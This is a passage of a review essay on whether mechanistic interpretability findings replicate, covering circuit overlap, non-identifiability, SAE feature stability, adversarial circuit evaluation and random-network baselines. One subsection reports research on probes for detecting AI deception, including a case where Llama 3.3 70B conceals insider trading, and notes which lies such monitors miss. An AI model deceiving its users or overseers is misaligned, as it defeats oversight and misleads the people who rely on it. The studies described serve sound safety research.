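The circuits' low accuracy probably explains much of the conflict. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and these were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. Two circuits that perform at chance will succeed on different prompts. Their accuracy may be low because Mahale used fast methods that estimate each edge's importance from gradients, instead of patching edges one by one. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a method of this kind on the larger Pythia models, its circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

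However, kappa was close to zero even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. At that level of accuracy, a low kappa means that two circuits make their few mistakes on different prompts. This would matter to a safety auditor who wants to know when the model will fail, but it is weak evidence that two different mechanisms produce the model's correct answers.

Mahale's results therefore support the claim that, with current tools, a statement about where GPT-2 Small handles indirect objects depends heavily on the analyst's settings. They do not establish that two accurate circuits for this task work in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues provide good evidence that low overlap alone does not imply different mechanisms. But they mostly used one search method, so their results don't show whether analysts with different methods would agree, or whether anyone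 would describe the shared core correctly.

### 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network

Better methods may never settle some disagreements between analysts, because the rival explanations fit all the evidence equally well. This problem is called non-identifiability. Geneticists face a version of it when people always inherit two variants together, since an association alone cannot show which one is responsible.

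In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly.

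They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The perfect circuits averaged about 536 valid interpretations each, roughly 45,500 in all.

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "A but not B" or "B but not A". Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to groups of neurons so that interventions on the network and on the algorithm always had the same effect. Both algorithms had matches of this kind, so a researcher who had thought of only one would have had apparently perfect evidence for it.

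When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

These networks are much simpler than a language model. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so the evidence rules out very few explanations. A language model handles a vast range of inputs, which might rule out most rival explanations, but it also has far more parts from which to build them. Nobody can exhaustively search a large model to find out which effect is stronger.

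There is a theoretical reason to expect some rival circuits in large models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions about transformers, that two circuits with few edges in common can both be faithful if they contribute almost the same amounts to the output. Small differences need not change the model's answer. If the right answer leads by 4 logits, for example, it stays ahead if every logit moves by less than 2. The theorem assumes that two such circuits exist, so it does not establish how common they are.

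Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists work successfully with two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour might be content with any explanation that works. But someone who wants to know whether a model reaches its answers by an honest route needs to rule out the alternatives, which the usual tests may be unable to do.

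### Instability that more data might fix

Circuits can also vary because the researcher used too few prompts or a noisy method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, from the same group at Grenoble, measured this kind of variation in GPT-2 Small and two versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, much as a geneticist treats an odds ratio.

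In GPT-2 Small, the effect of patching a single edge varied so much from prompt to prompt that its standard deviation was often about half its average. When the researchers estimated the effect with a fast gradient-based method instead of running each patch, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A search method then selects edges by applying a cut-off to these noisy scores, so a tiny change in score can add or remove edges near the cut-off.

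In the bootstrap test described earlier, with 100 samples, the circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The overlap was 79% for new datasets from the same generator and 80% for paraphrased prompts. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them, so each search had fewer distinct prompts to work with. This may explain why the overlap was lowest for samples from the same pool, which would seem to be the easiest test.

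Changing the method had a bigger effect. In one Llama model, some circuits for each of two tasks overlapped by less than 10% with the most typical circuit for the same task. For the indirect-object task, these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on about 70% of prompts or more. As in Mahale's study, some of the most unstable circuits were also poor ones that a researcher would have discarded after checking faithfulness.

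The Grenoble group does not treat this instability as proof of non-identifiability. Sampling noise should shrink with more prompts and better estimates, as it does with larger samples in genetics, whereas non-identifiability would remain with unlimited data. The group tentatively suggests that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 80%.

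Low overlap between circuits is a sensible warning sign, but overlap would be a poor criterion by itself. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, circuits from the same band overlapped by 39 to 80%, depending on the model, but did largely the same job. Testing whether the circuits still work on each other's prompts would be more informative.

### When is overlap meaningful?

High overlap can mislead too. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary version with one whose training forced 75% of the weights to zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each version overlapped by 67%, which suggests that both versions relied on much the same heads.

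However, many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so both lists filled with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 3%, even though the circuits and scores had not changed. Overlap between groups of connections was 16%, about what they would expect by chance.

They also repeated the search on the same version of the model, and the groups of connections it found overlapped by 78 to 80%. Overlap scores need to be compared with chance, and this one is only slightly higher than the 75 to 77% that random selections of the same size produced in the model with mostly zero weights.

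Other conclusions from the same study were more robust. Sheng and Fu trained models in three ways, and the ranking of the three by circuit size stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented attention heads differently. They also ablated components that appeared in the circuits for multi-step proofs but not in those for the corresponding single steps. In the model with mostly zero weights, accuracy on the multi-step proofs fell from nearly 100% to 30–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single steps barely changed. The ablation result is better evidence about what the components do than a list of shared heads, because it tests a prediction about behaviour.

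Circuits for different tasks can also overlap when an analyst describes them coarsely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in several models. With one popular search method, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma 2 models shared at least 62% of their components, and in one case the circuits for two quite different tasks, Boolean logic and identifying indirect objects, were identical. At the level of individual neurons, the overlap between tasks was at most 19%, except for two closely related sets of exam questions. Two analysts who name the same few heads may therefore have found parts that the model uses for many tasks.

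*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that researchers should compare circuits by faithfulness rather than overlap. It reports that two search methods both found circuits that shared many components with earlier hand-made ones, but one method's circuits were less faithful. Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the type of ablation, though, so the comparison is fair only if both circuits go through the same test.

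### Do sparse autoencoders learn the same features twice?

The same question applies to SAE features. An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Changing the seed is about the smallest change a second analyst could make, and it does not affect the model under study. If SAEs find the model's true features, then SAEs trained with different seeds should find nearly the same ones.

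Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 for both the vector that detects the feature and the vector that writes it back into the activations.

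In Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features still looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and another language model could use that description to predict fairly accurately when the feature would be active. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but some features with good explanations appeared in only one SAE. A convincing set of examples for a showcased feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, therefore doesn't show that another SAE would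 contain the same feature.

Agreement depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in older designs than in TopK SAEs, which use a fixed number of features for each token. Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that TopK SAEs can reach a consistency of 0.80 with suitable design choices. Their figure is an average similarity between matched features, so we can't compare it directly with the 30% and 42%, which are shares of features that pass a cut-off.

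The largest test so far is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other SAEs. That is much higher than in the earlier study, but the model and the SAEs were smaller than the Llama ones, and the paper compared only one of each feature's two vectors.

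The average hides a split. About half the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about a tenth were unstable and appeared in 5% or fewer. Different designs gave different proportions at similar levels of sparsity:

| SAE type | Features active per token | Variation in activations explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
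| Standard (ReLU) | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable design was the worst at reproducing the model's activations. With longer training, the share of unstable features in TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable features matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features and measured how well the SAE still reproduced the activations and how well GPT-2 then predicted the next token. Removing stable features did far more damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for the unstable features being active less often. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to superficial patterns, such as particular strings of letters or punctuation.

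As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every SAE, so they weren't just noise. The SAEs may have described that region using different directions, as two surveyors might map the same flat field, one measuring north and east and the other measuring along the hedges. To test this idea, the researchers created artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing with a new seed.

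This is another, milder form of non-identifiability. The SAEs identify the same region but divide it up differently, so a claim that the region exists can be reliable even if the names for individual features in it are arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

Researchers can also use the agreement between seeds to build a better SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept those most likely to reappear. They used these features to initialize a new SAE, which they trained briefly. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This method requires training several SAEs instead of one, much as geneticists had to pool their samples before they could tell which associations to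 trust.

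## Do findings hold for new inputs and other models?

Interpretability researchers can easily test a finding on new inputs because a template can produce thousands of them, but testing it on another model takes a new search. Unlike most candidate gene findings for depression, interpretability findings often hold up partly in both kinds of test. The general description still holds, but the exact components or the neat label don't.

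### A necklace for Stephen

Researchers usually report a circuit's average score, which can hide poor results on particular inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. Two of the circuits are in GPT-2 Small. One is the indirect object circuit, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The third, in a four-layer model, predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation will describe next.

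They compared each circuit with the full model using the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ p(t) ln[p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) is the probability the full model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability the circuit gives it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the full model were certain of a name, D would be −ln q(name). A score of 0.59 would then mean the circuit gave that name a probability of about 55%, and a score of 7 would mean less than 0.1%.

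Running a circuit alone meant replacing everything outside it with activations from a second prompt. In the matched test, the second prompt was very similar to the first. In the indirect object task, for example, it had the same place and object but different names. In the mixed test, the second prompt could be any other prompt from the same task. Each test covered a million prompt pairs.

| Circuit | Matched: average | Matched: worst | Mixed: average | Mixed: worst |
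|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The inputs on which the indirect object circuit failed look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. GPT-2 Small correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit scores "Jacob" much higher. In all ten of the worst-matched cases that the paper prints, the full model predicts the correct name and the circuit predicts the giver's.

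These failures barely change the average because they are rare. Only about one matched pair in 10,000 scored above 5.34. If one pair in 10,000 scores 7 instead of 0.6, the average rises by less than 0.001. A small test will probably miss such failures. If a circuit fails on one prompt in 1,000, a test of 100 random prompts has a 90% chance of containing no failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that it takes about 1,050 independent samples to find, fairly reliably, a score that 99% of inputs will not exceed. For 99.9% of inputs and a stricter standard of reliability, it takes about 31,000.

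The mixed test is harsher, and its fairness is debatable. In its favour, Wang and colleagues' explanation involves only names, so swapping the place and object outside the circuit should do no harm. But the activations from the second prompt may also push the output towards that prompt's own ending. In several of the worst mixed cases, the second prompt mentions Samuel and Adam and then has Daniel give away a drink, and the circuit outputs "them", the natural ending of that sentence. The matched results are therefore better evidence against the circuit, even though they are less dramatic.

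The researchers noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. When they grouped all the prompts by object, the results were especially bad for these two, but also bad for some others. The dataset has only eight objects, and the researchers thought of the explanation after seeing the failures. The explanation has the same weakness as the claim that 5-HTTLPR matters only in women, and needs to be tested on new objects, both romantic and not.

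The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst mixed cases, its top answer matched the full model's. It did worst in these cases because most of them paired a late starting year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a second prompt whose year ended in 01, which allows almost any.

The indirect object circuit is a reasonable account of what GPT-2 Small usually does on this task. It would be a poor basis for a safety guarantee, because nobody can yet predict which ordinary sentences the circuit gets wrong.

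### The same algorithm with different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models. Pythia's developers saved 154 snapshots of each model as it trained on 300 billion tokens. The study covered models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, picking a greater number, matching verbs to their subjects, and choosing "he" or "she" after a name. For each task, Tigges and colleagues searched each snapshot for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

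The types of component were fairly constant. Name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared in models of all sizes after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, around the time the models learned the task. The team also worked out the indirect object algorithm in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model and tested for its three steps elsewhere. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and a last group makes the right name more likely or the wrong one less likely. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the proposed heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step, and more than 70% at the last one. These shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

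Individual heads changed roles during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head predicted the next item in a sequence but lost that function late in training, just as a head six layers later took it up. The model's performance barely changed. A list of heads published at 20 billion tokens would have been partly wrong at 40 billion, although the description of the algorithm would still have been good.

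The models also differed. The smallest model that could do the task had no duplicate token heads, while the larger ones did. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of names that have already appeared, helped the Pythia models but had worked against the right answer in GPT-2 Small. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the greater-than task, at 0.9, meets that threshold.

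This is good evidence that one explanation can describe several models, but these models shared an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not extend beyond this family. They examined the algorithm in detail only for identifying indirect objects. Their tests also looked for known steps, so if a larger model had computed part of the answer in another way, the tests would have shown only that some of its behavior was unexplained.

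### Which letter is the answer?

Small models can do all four of those tasks. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how DeepMind's Chinchilla does a harder one, picking the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. With four options, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%.

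The standard methods worked at this scale. Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 feed-forward blocks, 32 heads and 13 blocks accounted for 80% of the total direct effect in favour of the right letter. Replacing the activations of all 45 at once with those from a different question made the model give mostly that question's answer. These results cover only the last stage of the circuit, because the team did not study how Chinchilla determines the right answer.

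Some of the heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output. The team suspected that these heads looked for "the Nth item in a list", and managed to compress what each head compares into three dimensions without hurting its performance on ordinary questions. They then changed the questions:

- With different punctuation between the options, or without the introductory sentence, the compressed version still worked.
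- With random letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A, B, C and D, it recovered only a third to a half of the performance.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The heads therefore seem to track position in a list, but partly in a way specific to the letters A to D. AI Frontiers counts this study among the field's disappointments, which seems harsh, because the researchers tested their proposed label on inputs that could have proved it wrong and reported that it was only partly right.

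### Heads that keep turning up

The induction head is the best candidate for a mechanism that many models share. It is the later of the two heads that complete "Mr D" as "Dursley" in the earlier example. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined it by a test that anyone can run, in which the model is given a sequence of random tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score.

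"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and found induction heads in every type with more than one layer. The heads formed suddenly, early in training, as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text (in-context learning). An ordinary one-layer model can't form these heads, because the mechanism needs one head to use the output of another in an earlier layer. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models showed the same sudden improvement. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, because the theory predicted the result of a deliberate change.

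The paper also suggests that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads destroyed almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no such ablations for their largest models, and they rate the evidence there as correlational. They note that other mechanisms might form at the same time and account for much of the in-context learning. It is well established that many models have induction heads, but the idea that these heads cause most in-context learning in large models was still a hypothesis when the paper came out.

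The 34 models are also less independent than 34 samples of people would be. The team trained each model once, and models that used the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Tigges and colleagues later found induction heads forming at a similar point in the training of Pythia, which came from other developers, so the evidence isn't limited to one team's models.

Even induction heads don't always work the same way. In most of the models Olsson and colleagues studied, an earlier head labels each token with the one before it. GPT-2 appears to have a second method, in which the earlier head finds the position of the previous copy of the current token and the induction head moves one place forward from there.

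Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second", are another strong case. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) tested heads on numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences, and counted a head as a successor head if it favoured the right next item for more than half of the items. It found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. But GPT-2 Large had none, although other GPT-2 models do.

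They also checked what the head does in ordinary text, using Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model. On 64 examples of numbered lists, it was the most important head for getting the right answer every time. In random text, however, continuing a sequence accounted for only about 38% of the head's contribution to better predictions. The head also helped to complete acronyms, copied earlier words and favoured larger numbers. The name "successor head" fits something the head does in many models, but it doesn't cover everything the head does.

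Both kinds of head help a model predict almost any text. Researchers have much less reason to expect every model to handle indirect objects in the same way, so the prevalence of induction heads is weak evidence about the typical circuit.

### The greater-than task with a new tool

A replication can also test the same model with a different method. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire returned to the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, where an earlier team had found neurons that favour years after the starting year. Goodfire used attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues had developed at Anthropic. It trained a replacement model with about 590,000 features, built a graph for one prompt about a war that began in 1711, and selected the most influential features. It then tested those features on about 100 starting years.

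The tool found features relevant to the task, including several that respond before large numbers, without the laborious experiments of the original study. But the results were less tidy than the original study's. The feature that contributed most to the answer 18 promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 1711. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Several features also seemed to do different things depending on whether Goodfire looked at the text that activated them or at their effect on the output.

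Goodfire suggests that choosing features from one prompt may have included some irrelevant ones. It also hand-picked the features it describes and didn't define a match in advance, so "broad similarities" could describe many results. Under the geneticists' rules, Goodfire's study would be an indirect replication. It supports the claim that GPT-2 Small has parts that favour later years, but doesn't confirm the role of the original neurons or how they combine.

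### Two explanations for the same arithmetic

When two candidate gene studies disagreed, usually at least one was wrong. Interpretability researchers can also disagree because they describe the same thing in different terms. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses such a case to argue that the field needs a system for checking its claims.

In this case, small networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of items. The network receives two permutations and must output the result of applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, which together form what mathematicians call a group.

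In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that networks trained on permutations turn each permutation into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and in effect multiply the matrices. They found the same family of solutions across networks, but which members each network learned, and in what order, seemed arbitrary. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported a different algorithm in networks trained on permutations of five and six items. In their account, the networks sort permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized classes derived from a smaller group inside the larger one.

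A smaller example shows how these accounts can overlap. Three items, A, B and C, have six permutations. We can write each one as a 3 × 3 grid, with a 1 wherever an item (column) moves to a place (row) and 0 elsewhere. If A moves to second place, B to first and C stays third, the grid is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third place | 0 | 0 | 1 |

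The matrix entry for "B moves to first place" is 1 for two of the six permutations, which form a coset, and 0 for the other four. A neuron that responds to this entry therefore responds to part of a matrix and also distinguishes permutations by coset, so one researcher could find evidence for matrices and another for cosets in the same neuron.

Both papers had passed peer review. A third paper, by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), brought the two accounts into one framework. According to Lan and colleagues, it showed that each was partly correct and that differences in method had prevented a direct comparison. To settle the matter, someone had to work out where the two explanations made different predictions. More replications of either study would not have settled it, because each team could have kept finding the pattern it was looking for.

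### Do probes transfer?

A probe can score well on data like its training data and fail elsewhere, because it may have learned something that only correlates with the concept. Gould and colleagues trained a probe to identify the last digit of numerals from 0 to 500, then tested it on number words, months, days and Roman numerals. It was right for 94 of 102 items (for March, the correct answer was 3). Three of the eight errors were days of the week. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's answers using similar features from an SAE. This worked for many numbers and some months but failed for days and letters.

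Probes for deception matter more for safety, and their results depend on the kind of lie. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple material, such as answers the model gave after instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on more realistic cases, including one in which Llama 3.3 70B conceals insider trading. The probe scored a deceptive response above an honest one with a probability of 0.96 to 0.999, depending on the dataset. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

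The probe transfers impressively, but a 1% false alarm rate is high if lies are rare. Suppose a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. Low base rates made most candidate gene findings false in the same way. The researchers considered the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

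*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of lies, with 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four models. Its seven datasets vary the model's reason for lying and what it lies about. The three detection methods tested, including probing, consistently missed certain kinds of lie. They did so especially when a reader could not have spotted the lie from the conversation alone, which is when looking inside the model would be most useful.

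### How far does a claim reach?

These results are hard to summarise as "replicated" or "failed" because the claims have several parts. Sean Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* proposes five ways a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another. The evidence in the last column comes from the studies above and Trott's own experiment.

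| Dimension | What the models would share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Components that do the same job | Strong for induction heads, good for successor heads |
| Position | The same layer, or a similar relative depth | Weak |
| Development | Appearance at a similar point in training | Strong within the Pythia family |
| Relations | Similar connections to other components | Good for indirect objects in Pythia, mixed for induction heads |
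| Configuration | Similar geometry in the weights or activations | Little tested |

The experiment looked at attention heads that focus on the previous token, one of the simplest things a head can do. It compared four Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, each trained with nine different random seeds. In nearly all of the training runs, these heads appeared after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' location varied much more than their timing. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest such head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

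The average correlation between the training curves of two versions was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. This agreement on timing is a little less impressive than it sounds, because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will be highly correlated. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether they affected the output.

Still, the framework makes it easier to say what a failed replication counts against. If a head with the same function turns up in a different layer, this refutes a claim about position and leaves the claim about function intact. A researcher can therefore report the indirect object finding at several levels:

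- In GPT-2 Small, these 26 heads reproduce most of the model's preference for the right name, on average, for prompts from 15 templates.
- In Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, heads with similar functions carry out similar steps, although the individual heads change during training.
- Transformers in general identify indirect objects in this way.

The evidence supports the first statement, apart from the sensitivity to scoring methods described earlier, and supports the second fairly well. Nobody has tested anything close to the third. Testing it would require a representative sample of transformers. Trott points out that no such sample exists, since the available models reflect what companies and researchers wanted.

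Trott argues that even if automated tools can find the circuits in each new model, researchers will still need a way to say how those circuits resemble one another. Interpretability researchers also have a more practical reason to state at the start which inputs, models and kind of correspondence a claim covers. Once they have, they can't respond to each failure by narrowing the claim, as supporters of the 5-HTTLPR interaction did.

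## Do the methods find more than chance or a simpler method would?

A method can repeatedly find the same circuit or feature because it would produce that result regardless of what the model has learned. To check for this, researchers need to run the method on a case where there is nothing to find and use the result as a chance baseline. They also need to compare the finding with what a much simpler method gives, because a result can easily beat chance and still add nothing to what the simpler method shows.

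### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

The best-known chance baseline comes from *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner measured a signal related to blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity seemed to respond to the photographs (p < 0.001), and so did a smaller cluster in its spine.

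A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so around 130 should pass that threshold by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the salmon's response disappeared, even when they relaxed the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.25. They also checked five journals and found that 25 to 40% of the relevant brain-imaging papers from 2008 had not made this correction.

### An untrained network that seems to judge films

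Méloux and colleagues ran a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied were correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A probe could also tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

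The correlations resemble the salmon's response, since some directions will pass by chance if a researcher tests enough of them. Luck is a worse explanation for the probe's success, because the researchers scored it on sentences held out from its training. More likely, a random network transforms the words without erasing the differences between them. A sentence with "dreadful" in it still produces different activations from one with "delightful", and the probe can learn the difference. The probe would then be detecting real information about sentiment, but that information would come from the input rather than from anything the model had learned.

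Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a probe. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained model with many random copies of it:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

The comparison used 20 random networks, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. To pass at the 0.05 threshold, a layer of the trained model had to beat all 20. Every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing on sentiment, but none passed this test. On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. A third test used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations for their names. Probes on the final layers did better than probes on random networks that kept the trained model's word vectors, so the model had learned more about location than those vectors contain.

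The sentiment result shows that a probe's score can look impressive even when most of it comes from the words themselves. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its later layers tended to beat the random networks by a wider margin. The test was also coarse because it used only 20 random networks, and correcting for BERT's 12 layers would take about 240.

Researchers had known about this problem for years. Adebayo and colleagues published the test of saliency maps on randomised models, mentioned earlier, in 2018. Around the same time, other researchers found that probes could recover a surprising amount of information from random language networks. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed another check, the control task, which gives each word an arbitrary label. If a probe learns the arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones, its score may reflect its ability to memorise words.

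### Do features need a trained model?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to predict which words would activate the feature. The prediction scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially at larger sizes.

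In another condition, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. In the random models, a given word always had the same vector. That consistency seems to be enough for an SAE to learn features that a language model can describe, such as one that responds to a single word.

The features themselves did differ between trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in random models responded to only one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. So SAEs can detect things a model has learned, but the usual interpretability score is a poor way to tell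 whether they have. This weakens one of the better pieces of evidence in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the finding that randomly chosen features are easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. It matters less for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because activating that feature changed what the model wrote.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the model trained and made part of the SAE random instead. First, they tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations, which is usually considered a decent score, but found almost none of the features. One of those three designs found only three features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features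 were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and the others found 7 to 9%.

The next tests used real activations, mostly from the language model Gemma 2 2B. In one version of the SAE, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. This version nearly matched a fully trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). It did equally well on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris.

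Training could still change the "close to random" directions substantially. The rule allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length could come from training. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Even then, the SAE could learn when each feature should be active. Training clearly improves SAEs on some measures, but in one comparison the score for picking out concepts was 0.70 with or without learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

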